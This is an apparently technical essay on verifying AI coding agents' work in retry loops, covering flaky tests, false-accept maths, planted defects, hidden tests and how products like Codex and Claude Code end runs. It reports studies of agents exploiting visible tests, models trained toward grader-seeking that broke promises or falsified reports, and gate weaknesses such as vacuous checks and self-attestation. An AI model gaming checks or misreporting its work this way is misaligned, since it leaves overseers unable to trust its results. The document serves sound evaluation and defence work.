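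At Google in 2016, about 84% of test results that changed from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Replying to readers of its post on the subject, Google (2016) said it reran tests only if they were marked as flaky or a user asked. It didn't accurately count how often flaky tests hid real bugs. One reader's company ran every new test in a loop for a week before allowing it to block anything.

That precaution makes particular sense for tests that agents write. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as people's, mainly because agents were careless with random values and files. An agent that adds tests to the baseline may therefore make the veto broader but less reliable.

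Reruns don't help when a check fails consistently for a reason unrelated to the change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) treats such failures as a separate problem. For example, the card processor may have changed its test server overnight. The harness can detect this by running the failed check again on the old code. If the check now fails there too, the change didn't cause the failure.

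Some checks can give different results each time they run, such as whether a shop's chatbot explains refunds correctly. For these, *AgentAssay* (2026) compares pass rates before and after the change. It reports a regression if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It reports a pass only if there were enough runs to detect such a drop. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A fall from 9 out of 10 correct answers to 7 out of 10 would be inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 29% of the time. A fall from 90 out of 100 to 70 out of 100 would count as a regression if the team had decided that a 20-point drop matters.

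Safety rules may need a stricter standard. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) runs each safety check three to five times and requires every run to pass, since a prohibited action in one run out of five is still a breach. This reverses the database developers' rule, and it suits checks whose failure does far more harm than a delay. Applying it to every check would stop most work. A veto that allowed no broken tasks would have rejected all eleven candidates in Zhang's main example, since even the best broke two.

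### Changes that are meant to break something

Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. A check that a customer can get a refund on day 20 has always passed, but should now fail. The veto would block an agent that did what the owner asked.

The developer should retire that check before the run starts and add one for the new rule. Pan and colleagues did the equivalent in their benchmark by dropping old tests from the point where the original developers deliberately changed the behaviour. The worker can propose retiring a check, but it shouldn't make the decision. The agent in the cleo chain wrongly decided on its own that there was nothing to protect.

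Whoever decides whether to retire a check needs to know why it exists. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends recording which policy each regression case protects. A note such as "refund period, set by the owner in March" helps a developer quickly retire the right check. Without it, somebody has to guess whether a strange old test is obsolete or the only protection for a customer in an unusual situation.

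Sometimes the behaviour is still right but the test is too tied to the old code. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, sets conditions for replacing a test with an equivalent one:

1. The new test passes on the agent's code, and no test that passed before now fails.
2. The new test still fails on the original code, so it really tests the change.
3. A reviewer confirms that it hasn't dropped any behaviour the request called for.

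Of 62 refused replacements, 47 failed the first automatic condition and 6 failed the second. The other 9 met both, but the reviewer found that they had dropped required behaviour.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes a stricter rule, that a team may add regression cases but never remove them. This is a good rule for the worker but too strict for the people who own the product, because a suite that only grows will eventually enforce refund rules that nobody wants. It will also get slower, and flaky tests will have more chances to block good work.

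A redesign is more difficult because it may have to break things temporarily to reach a better result. If the shop switches to storing every amount in cents, the first commit may break 30 checks that stay broken until the last commit. A veto at each commit would block the first one, and the agent might settle for small patches to the old design.

Often the agent can avoid the problem by changing the order of the work. It keeps the old function, adds a new one that works in cents, moves the callers over one at a time, and deletes the old function when nothing uses it. Every check can pass throughout, although the shop has to maintain both versions during the move.

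When that isn't possible, the agent can work on a separate branch where the veto doesn't apply until the branch is ready to merge. The agent then loses the main benefit of testing each commit, which is knowing which one broke a check. The developer can limit this loss by listing the 30 checks that may fail in advance and applying the veto to all the others at every commit. The exemption should end at the merge, when the 30 must pass again unless the developer has retired them.

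## When the verifier passes bad work or rejects good work

Suppose the shop's developer lets an agent keep trying overnight until the gate accepts its work, and in the morning finds the task marked "done" in the log. The gate may have approved an invoice page that overcharges customers (a false accept). It may also have spent half the night rejecting pages that were fine (false rejects). How far the developer can trust the log depends on how often the gate makes each mistake and how often the agent gets the work right.

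### A loop that runs until the gate accepts

Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the chance that the gate accepts a wrong attempt, and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

```
right and accepted:     q(1 - b)
wrong and accepted:     (1 - q)a
rejected, so try again: everything else
```

Only the first two outcomes end the loop, so the share of accepted work that is right is:

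```
q(1 - b) / ( q(1 - b) + (1 - q)a )
```

If 30% of attempts are right, and the gate rejects 5% of right attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the share of accepted work that is right is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. About one accepted result in nine is wrong, even though the gate stops 95% of wrong attempts. If the false-accept rate rises to 23.3%, which one research group measured for its own gates, only 64% of accepted work is right.

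The same gate is worth less on a harder task, because it has more wrong attempts to let through. With a 5% false-reject rate throughout:

| Attempts that are right | Accepted work that is right, if *a* is 5% | Accepted work that is right, if *a* is 23.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 90% |
| 30% | 89% | 64% |
| 5% | 50% | 18% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes an impossible task, such as getting checkout under 120 milliseconds when the card processor alone takes 150, so any acceptance is a mistake. With a 5% false-accept rate, the chance that the gate rejects 20 independent attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of the time, the run ends with the task wrongly marked as done.

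The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how many runs end with a wrong result. With the first set of figures, 100 runs of one attempt each produce about 28 right results, 4 wrong ones and 68 unfinished runs. Allowing up to ten attempts per run changes this to about 87 right, 11 wrong and 2 unfinished. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that published reliability figures for agents usually don't account for the number of attempts allowed. Two teams with the same worker and the same gate can issue identical certificates of success even if one allowed a single attempt and the other ten.

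False rejections mostly waste time. If the verifier rejected half of all correct attempts instead of 5%, the average run would need 5.4 attempts instead of 3.1. The share of accepted work that is correct would also fall, from 89% to 81%, because each correct attempt the verifier rejects leads to another attempt, which may be wrong and still pass.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, with the same *q*, *a* and *b* every time. Real loops depart from this in both directions. A worker that learns why it failed may do better next time, and a deterministic gate won't change its verdict on work it has already refused. But a worker may also learn from each rejection how to satisfy the gate without getting better at the task, which would raise *a* during the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues think this is likely but don't have enough data to test it.

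### Measuring a gate with planted defects

To use the formula, a team needs to know its gate's error rates. If the gate's author writes some broken examples and checks that the gate refuses them, the test mostly measures whether the author was consistent, because the examples contain faults the author already had in mind.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead plant defects that the author didn't choose. They start from finished work that the gate has accepted. A program then makes copies, some with edits that ruin the work, such as emptying a file, and others with harmless edits that a good gate should still accept. Each copy is therefore labelled good or bad in advance by the kind of edit it received. The false-accept rate is the share of ruined copies that the gate accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of harmlessly edited copies that it refuses.

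The editing program must work without information about what the gate checks, so an automatic test blocks any version that loads a gate, reads a gate's source code, handles a particular task differently or starts another program. The program's mechanical edits can't test a requirement about how two files fit together, so the researchers added a second set of defects, written by five coding agents. The agents saw a task's purpose and the finished work, but not the gate, and wrote edits that met the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. These edits exposed 16 faults, including four in a single gate that the mechanical edits couldn't test at all.

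The researchers found 47 defects in shipped code, counting each fault separately even if several were in the same gate. In 20 cases, a gate accepted ruined work, and in another 14, it still did so after a first repair. In 11, the gate reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected. In the other two, it rejected good work. After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 ruined copies, which is compatible with an actual false-accept rate of up to 1.8%.

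The researchers then froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of damage. The earlier mechanical edits had destroyed the whole file, whereas the new edits kept its structure and removed the substance, for example by leaving every heading in a contract and deleting the text underneath. The gates accepted 14 of 60 copies damaged this way (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 35%). The researchers had already repaired the same fault in one gate but not in others that closely resembled it, and three of the 14 copies passed those unrepaired gates.

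So the zero showed only that the old defects no longer exposed weaknesses in the gates, not that the gates were sound. The 23.3% isn't a general error rate either, because the researchers aimed the new edits at a likely weakness, and few agents will submit a contract with no clauses. The *a* in the formula refers to the mistakes a particular worker makes, so a team that has kept records of its agents' past failures should plant defects that resemble them.

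Somebody also has to check that a planted defect is really a defect. The new edits at first seemed to produce 21 false accepts out of 67, but the gate was right to accept seven of them. One requirement banned fixed pauses in tests, and an edit that emptied the tests met it by removing the pauses too. In the second set, an agent changed a quantity on an invoice from 50 to 50.0 and reported that it had broken the invoice. The checker should compare the edit with the written requirement and must not discard a defect merely because the gate missed it, since a team that did so would always measure a false-accept rate of zero.

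### Two flaws that reviewers miss

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute all 47 defects to vacuous checks, like the one that passed an empty set of accounts, but vacuous checks can't explain the two gates that rejected good work. They also searched their own software's tests for vacuous checks and found 14. Three were security tests that examined every tool an agent could use, and they still passed when the researchers removed all the tools.

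Knowing about the flaw did little to prevent it. An author wrote one of the 14 tests after spending the day fixing vacuous checks elsewhere. The researchers' first program for finding such tests recognised only one of the two common forms, tests that check each item in a list and so check nothing if the list is empty. It missed tests that collect the bad items and then confirm that there are none, which also pass on an empty list.

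The other flaw is self-attestation, where a check gets its answer from the thing it is checking. For example, the shop's gate might calculate what an order should cost by calling the new shop's pricing function. If the invoice shows €4,000 and the function returns €4,000, the gate passes the work even if that price is wrong. Requiring the invoice to exist wouldn't help, because nothing is missing. The gate needs a price from a source the worker can't change, such as the old invoices.

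Self-attestation can also corrupt the record of a run. Bhardwaj and colleagues' system logged which gate produced each verdict, but the harness relied on the gate to report its own name, which could have been false. The harness had started the gate and could identify it without that report, so the fix was to log the identity of the gate it had started.

Planted defects couldn't have exposed this fault, because they change the work and not the code that reads it. Two coding agents that hadn't written the system found the fault when they audited it. For each value a gate relies on, a reviewer should ask whether the worker could have set it. The reviewer can then substitute a worker that supplies false values and see whether the gate still rejects bad work.

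### Passing the tests that the worker can see

A gate can be free of both flaws and still check too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's success on visible tests overstates the quality of its program. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the first set, which checks one feature at a time, as often as it likes. It never sees the second set, which tests those features in combination, as a real user would use them.

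For a database, separate visible tests check that a query can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A hidden test checks all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that fully meets the specification should pass both sets.

Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the harness organised its attempts. Weaker models generally had larger gaps, and the gap also grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those that need more than 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size is only a rough guide, because some short tasks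 had awkward combinations of features and some long ones were easy to divide up.

The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. That label seems too broad, because they rarely found deliberate exploits when they examined the programs by hand. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent that tried honestly but couldn't make the features work together would show the same gap. The label matters little to the shop, because the program fails its customers either way.

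The harness can make the problem worse. In one run, an agent built a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that exploited the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The harness kept the version with the best visible score, which was the exploit. A loop that generates many candidates and keeps the highest scorer tends to select candidates that its verifier overrates.

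Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. Tests that combined features cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but the gap grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Extra tests are useful when the agent could do the work but had no reason to, and less useful when the work is too hard for it.

### Training that teaches models to please the grader

A model trained on a grader's scores might learn to do what users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it learned.

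Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that follow their users from models that follow the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that improved its abilities but included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy should shift toward the style the grader is said to reward if the model follows the grader, or toward the style users are said to prefer if it follows them.

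Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed little during training. This suggests that training made the model more attentive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

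| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, produced a similar pattern. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by another group. When the grader's supposed preference changed, this version's coding style shifted towards the new preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

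These are research versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and on two of the four main coding tests the rise during training was small or uncertain. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which further reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating in OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

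Testing a gate with planted mistakes may therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Planted mistakes show how often the gate misses faults that occur regardless of what it checks, but a worker that tries to pass the gate will look for the faults it misses. The 9% in the table also suggests that such a worker may behave well if it expects the verifier to reward honesty. This is a reason to check explicitly for honest reporting, but it does not justify relying on good behaviour where nobody checks.

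### Tests that reject correct work

False rejects get less attention, partly because the people who write checks rarely notice them. Before building their measuring tool, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faulty gates by hand. The gate's author had documented the weakness in three of the four that accepted bad work, but in neither of the two that rejected good work. Six cases are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that authors can document a gap they know about, while a check ends up too strict because its author didn't think of some correct solution.

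Even heavily reviewed tests can have this fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repairs, and three experts had screened each one for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases:

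| Fault | Share of the audited problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of the solution that the problem never specifies | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the problem never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests call a function by a name that the problem description doesn't give, so a repair that works but uses another name fails.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. The faults also favoured models that had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the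 required name from the software's release notes.

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time the errors ran in both directions, with some tests too strict and others checking so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

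In a loop, an unfair test does more harm than lowering a score. A test that requires the wrong answer rejects every correct attempt, whereas the formula assumes that false rejects are random and another attempt may pass. For a task with such a test, the false-reject rate is 100%, the first term of the formula is zero, and the gate can accept only wrong work. A worker that keeps trying will either run out of attempts or change correct code until it passes the test.

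### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Code can pass fair tests and still be something nobody wants to keep. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

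The reviewers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so their standards were stricter than the original ones, or at least inconsistent with them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the reviewers would still have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some refusals were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the change broke different code or didn't fix the reported problem, so these were false accepts by any standard.

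The study covers models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, so METR doesn't conclude that they were unable to write acceptable code. The result is still relevant to a loop that stops when the tests pass, because it stops before anyone has reviewed the code.

METR also checked for false rejects and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable change in only 1 of 27 problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because that audit concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing.

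In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a verifier that applies a maintainer's standards. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. Some checks are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, and others use a language model to judge code quality. A good solution may use different names from the original, so another model can adapt the tests to the solution before they run.

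Whether a verifier's decision counts as an error depends on how "right" is defined. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so an ordinary test would pass the change. The benchmark fails it because if somebody later made the function send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. This is a false reject if the requirement is correct output, but passing the change would be a false accept if the requirement is code that others can safely maintain. A team has to decide which requirement it wants before it can measure either error rate.

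### How far the remedies go

The most direct defence against work that fits only the visible tests is to hide some tests from the agent. The shop could let the agent test against half of last month's orders and keep the other half for the gate. If the work passes every visible order but fails many hidden ones, passing the visible tests is no longer much evidence of quality.

The hidden checks become less effective with use. Each time the gate reports which hidden order failed, that order becomes a visible test, and even a bare rejection reveals some information over many attempts. The shop can move failed orders to the visible half and replace them from its records, but a team without such a supply should run the hidden checks rarely. Hidden checks must also follow from the written request, or they will repeat the faults of SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues have each task's author write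 a second valid solution, as different as possible from the first, to test whether the checks wrongly reject it. The author also acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with bad work. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, although they once describe this as the reduction in false accepts and elsewhere as the reduction in all errors.

Protecting the test files is necessary, but it only prevents cheating that alters them. It would have stopped the model that learned to cheat on coding tests this way. It would not have helped with most of the SpecBench programs that failed the hidden tests, which left the visible tests alone but didn't implement what the specification required.

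Planted defects test the gate itself, provided the team keeps adding new kinds. A new kind of defect raised the measured false-accept rate from zero to 23.3%, while more defects of the old kind would have exposed no false accepts. The team should also rerun its defects as the program changes, because a gate can become less reliable even if nobody edits it. For example, if the shop moves its invoices to a new folder, a gate that looks in the old one may find nothing to check and pass everything.

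None of these methods directly shows how much accepted work is good, so people have to examine a random sample of it. If the shop's developer reviews 100 accepted changes and finds 8 bad ones, the true share of bad changes is probably between 4% and 15%. This estimate doesn't require knowing *q*, *a* or *b*, and it covers the faults the agent makes, including any that nobody thought to plant. Each bad change can then become a new test or planted defect.

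People are imperfect verifiers too, as the 68% in METR's study shows. OpenAI had five or more engineers review each problem, which few teams could do for routine work. With less effort, two people can review each sampled change separately and discuss only those they disagree on. The sample should also include rejected work, because an agent working overnight will probably just try again when a gate wrongly rejects its work, whereas a person would usually complain.

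## How a run ends: success, budget, stalemate and escalation

A verifier that can only return "done" or "not yet" can keep a loop running forever. An online shop's agent, for example, can't get checkout under 120 milliseconds while the card processor takes 150, so a sound verifier rejects every attempt. An unfair test can cause the same endless loop on a task that is possible.

If a run could end only in success, a deterministic gate would keep rejecting attempts at an impossible task until someone noticed the cost. A gate whose verdicts vary would eventually accept a wrong attempt and mark the task as done. A harness therefore needs other ways to end a run and must record them separately from success.

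### Five outcomes

Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a run exactly one of five outcomes, which they call done, halt, pause, killed and error:

| Outcome | What stopped the run | Example from the shop | What somebody should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | The gate passed the work | Every new invoice matches the old one | Use the work |
| Budget exhausted (halt) | The run used up its attempts, time or money, or stopped making progress | After ten attempts, checkout still takes 160 milliseconds | Change the task, the budget or the worker |
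| Waiting for approval (pause) | The next step needs a person's consent | The agent wants to refund a real customer | Approve or refuse |
| Killed | A person used the kill switch, or the worker changed a protected file | The developer sees the agent deleting orders | Find out what the agent did |
| Verifier failure (error) | The gate could not judge the work | The file of old invoices is missing | Repair the check |

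"Done" is the only outcome that requires a passing verdict, so it is the only one that amounts to a claim about the work. The agent in a killed run may have been one command from finishing, or it may have left the shop broken. When a run exhausts its budget, the gate has rejected every attempt, but it may have been wrong to do so. In the LoopSkill trial, seven runs produced correct solutions that the system never recorded as finished. If a job has several steps, some may have passed before the run stopped, and the log will list them.

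The outcomes also need to stay separate because they call for different responses. More attempts may help a run that exhausted its budget, but not one whose gate can't find the old invoices. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the same reasoning to time limits: a run that exceeds the limit declared by the loop's author has exhausted its budget, while a single turn that exceeds the operator's timeout is an error.

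Confusing an exhausted budget with success is worse. *The agent said it ran the checks* (Sarajčić, 2026) describes a case in Codex, where a developer can attach a check that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. Codex could report a completed turn and return exit code 0 even after the run had used up its verification budget. A script that read only the exit code would have recorded a success. Sarajčić relies on the check's recorded result instead.

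### Limiting attempts and repairs

A single loop is easy to bound by stopping the run after a set number of attempts, such as four. A job with several steps is harder to bound, because the fault may lie in an earlier step. Suppose the payment migration has five steps, and the invoice step fails because the payment step changed a shared function. Retrying the invoice step won't help. The harness has to reopen the payment step and rerun every step that depends on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a repair.

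A repair also has to restore the attempts of the steps it reopens, or they would have none left to use. But if the number of remaining attempts can rise, an attempt limit alone no longer guarantees that the run will stop. The solution is a limit on the number of repairs, *R*, for the whole job. If the steps have attempt limits *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, then:

```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₙ)
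```

Each of the five steps can be attempted up to four times, so one pass allows at most 20 attempts. With *R* = 3, the job can run its original pass and three repair passes, for a maximum of 4 × 20 = 80 attempts. The developer can calculate this limit before starting the run.

The proof that a run ends uses two counts, the attempts left in the current pass and the repairs left in the job. Each attempt reduces the attempts left by one. A repair may restore attempts, but it reduces the repairs left by one, and nothing restores repairs. A run can therefore make only a limited number of repairs, with a limited number of attempts between them. It will end as long as each attempt and check eventually ends and no step is waiting for a person.

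The bound is loose because it assumes that every repair reruns every step. If the steps run in order and all three repairs return to step two, each repair reruns only four steps, and the maximum is 20 + 3 × 16 = 68.

The repair limit has to cover the whole job. Suppose instead that each step could request three repairs, and that every repair restored this allowance along with the attempts. The invoice step needs totals in euros, but the admin tool needs them in cents. The invoices fail, so the harness reopens the payment step and the agent switches the totals to euros. The admin tool then fails, so the harness reopens the payment step and the agent switches them back to cents. Because each repair restores both steps' allowances, the cycle can continue forever without any step exceeding its limit.

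Bhardwaj and colleagues present this as a danger of any per-step limit, which is too strong, because the allowances would eventually run out if nothing restored them. But a job with five steps and three repairs allowed for each could make 15 repairs and up to 320 attempts, compared with 80 attempts under a shared limit of three repairs.

The count must also survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues count repairs from the log because a counter in memory would return to zero whenever the program restarted. When they removed this protection, the test never finished. Claude Code resets its turn count, timer and token count when a user resumes a session with an active goal, according to Anthropic. Those figures can't serve as a limit on the whole task.

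### Limits on time and money

A limit of 80 attempts does little to limit cost if one attempt can run all night. *FAOPs* (2026), which presents a formal notation for agent workflows, treats a workflow as bounded only if every action has an enforceable limit on time and cost. Every loop must also have a maximum number of passes, including loops in error-handling code. A timeout must lead to a bounded response or an explicit failure, never to unlimited retries. Such a workflow isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it will either finish or report failure within its budget.

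A timeout in the harness may not stop the spending. If the shop's agent starts a load test on rented servers and the harness stops waiting for it, the servers may keep running and incurring charges. *FAOPs* therefore also calls for limits on the remote service where needed.

Even on an organization's own machine, a configured limit may not be enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this fault in their own system, which checked elapsed time against the limit only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

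Fixing this exposed another mistake. 65 of the researchers' 69 loops allowed 60 seconds in total for ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds to complete a single turn. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration worker that needed less than half a second. The researchers now allow 90 seconds per attempt and have tests that fail if anyone removes the enforcement. Other teams can check each of their own limits by removing it and seeing which test fails.

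The gate is exempt from the run's time limit, because a check that stops halfway gives no verdict. A run can therefore last as long as its declared limit plus the gate's timeout. In the standard setup the two are equal, so a run with a one-hour limit could take two hours.

### Detecting a stall

Hard limits end a hopeless run eventually, but a stall detector can end it sooner. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, the developer sets a window of *w* attempts, and the run stops after that many in a row without progress. If the attempt limit is *m* and the last progress came at attempt *j*, the run makes at most min(*m*, *w* + *j*) attempts. With a window of three and a limit of ten, that gives:

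| Last attempt that made progress | Run stops after | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |

In a test with an artificial worker, the harness stopped at exactly these points. With real agents, avoiding seven attempts would typically save about six minutes and the tokens for seven turns.

Deciding what counts as progress is difficult. Bhardwaj and colleagues define it by the gate's evidence rather than the worker's report of its efforts, but their software checks for changed files instead. Most versions of the detector compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run, so one early edit made every later attempt look productive. Even a version without this flaw could mistake a rewritten comment for progress.

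For the migration, the harness could count the invoices that differ from the old shop's. An agent that keeps swapping one fault for another would change that count at every attempt without making progress, so the harness should require a new best result within the window. If the counts are 40, 12, 15, 12 and 14, the last progress came at the second attempt, and a window of three attempts ends the run after the fifth. A short window can also stop good work, such as a redesign that must break several checks before it repairs them, so the developer should allow a longer window for such tasks.

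Commercial products use a simpler signal, which is whether the agent is using tools. According to OpenAI, Codex doesn't start another automatic turn after one in which the agent used no tools. Claude Code returns control to the user after several such turns in a row. These rules stop an agent that only produces text, but not one that keeps making and undoing the same edit.

Claude Code also checks for stuck background tasks, since it doesn't evaluate the goal while they are running. After 30 minutes, it lists the tasks and prompts the agent to read their output, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. Later reminders come less often. An idle session now gets at most three reminders until the user sends another message, whereas earlier versions had no cap.

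### Who decides in current products

The main products differ in who decides that the task is complete and on what evidence:

| Product | Who or what decides | Basis for the decision | What else can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex goals | The worker | Its own audit of files, tests, logs and other evidence | The budget, an obstacle or the user |
| Claude Code `/goal` | A separate small model | The conversation | A verdict of "impossible", repeated turns without tool use, some errors or the user |
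| Claude Code Stop hook | A script or prompt written by the user | For a script, whatever it reads or runs | A cap on how often the hook can block, or the user |
| DeepSeek's harness | The worker | Its own declaration | A cap on rounds |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework, with looping on | An evaluator or rule chosen by the developer | Whatever the developer gives it | An iteration limit |

After each turn, Codex starts another if the goal is active, the budget hasn't run out and no other work is pending. Codex instructs the worker to compare the goal with concrete evidence before marking it complete. Only the user or the system can pause or clear the goal, or record that the budget has run out. When the budget runs out, the worker stops its main work, summarises what it has done and names the next useful step. OpenAI stresses that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the goal.

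Codex keeps success and exhaustion separate, but it lets the worker decide whether the task has succeeded. It therefore fails even the simplest condition for independence, that the worker and the gate are separate. The audit may include real tests, but the worker chooses and interprets them. On BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before almost every submission, and passing them made little difference to whether the work was correct.

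OpenAI's two guides also give different impressions of how much evidence the worker needs. One says that Codex shouldn't mark a goal complete just because the model believes it is probably done. The other, *Follow a goal*, says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and describes the run as a background task that users don't need to monitor. Running Codex this way is reasonable for a prototype, but risky for the shop's payment code.

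After each turn in a `/goal` run, Claude Code sends the goal's condition and the conversation to a small, fast model. If the verdict is "not yet", the model's reason guides the next turn. If it is "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure with the reason. Claude Code also clears the goal after errors that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, but keeps it active after temporary ones, such as an overloaded server.

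The "impossible" verdict would let the checkout run end, provided the conversation included the card processor's 150 milliseconds. The verdict can also be wrong, because an evaluator that sees only the conversation may accept a worker's claim that a hard task is hopeless. That mistake does less harm than a false "met" because the record shows a failure and the user can set the goal again.

The evaluator is separate from the worker, but it reads the conversation rather than examining the work directly. The conversation is better evidence than a closing message alone because it includes real test output as well as the worker's claims. But the evaluator can't run a test that the worker skipped or open a test file to see whether the worker weakened it.

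Anthropic suggests limiting the number of turns by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal condition. Read literally, that condition is met after 20 turns even if the tests still fail, so Claude Code could record the goal as achieved. A limit in the harness would keep running out of turns separate from achieving the goal.

A Stop hook runs each time Claude finishes a turn and can send it back to work. `/goal` is a temporary Stop hook that uses a model, but a permanent one can run a script. The shop's script could build every component, run the full test suite and compare the invoices. It would be separate from the worker and would inspect the work directly. For the script to be fully independent, the developer must also prevent the worker from editing it, the hook's settings and the reference data. Of the options in the table, this comes closest to an independent gate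 without much extra software. Sarajčić notes that the hook ensures the checks run but doesn't ensure they are good.

The harness DeepSeek released in August 2026 was a developer preview, according to TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026). Its goal loop gives the same objective to one fresh worker after another, up to a maximum number of rounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this maximum was the only limit on the whole run, because DeepSeek had postponed limits on tokens, price and time. The harness doesn't check the work, so it has no gate to which the independence conditions could apply.

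DeepSeek describes this limitation in four documents in the preview. The model also receives a reminder of it with every request, and a test checks the reminder's wording. A team could add its own evaluator in what DeepSeek calls "a separate policy layer". The harness has since moved to what DeepSeek calls a public preview. Bhardwaj and colleagues expected it to keep changing, so a team should check the current rule before relying on it.

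Microsoft released the harness in its Agent Framework in July 2026, but not the feature that restarts an agent until a completion condition holds. According to Microsoft (2026), developers could turn looping on, with a warning, while it gathered more customer feedback. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that this was still the case. The released version limits the number of tool-calling rounds in a request, but that limit applies whether or not the work is done.

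With looping on, an evaluator or a simple rule decides whether to run the agent again. Either one operates in the same runtime as the agent, and the framework doesn't require it to be independent. A developer could write an evaluator that runs protected checks on the finished files, or one that only asks the agent whether it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented limit on total tokens or elapsed time.

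LangChain, which makes software for building agents, combines some of these approaches in its coding agent. According to LangChain's *Goals and rubrics*, the agent drafts acceptance criteria, the user approves or edits them, and a model grades each turn against them. The user can choose the grading model and cap the number of grading rounds. The agent can mark a goal as blocked, so it can stop work on an impossible task without claiming success. Because the user approves the criteria, they are somewhat independent of the agent, but the grade still depends on what evidence the grader sees.

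### Why the products don't always run the tests

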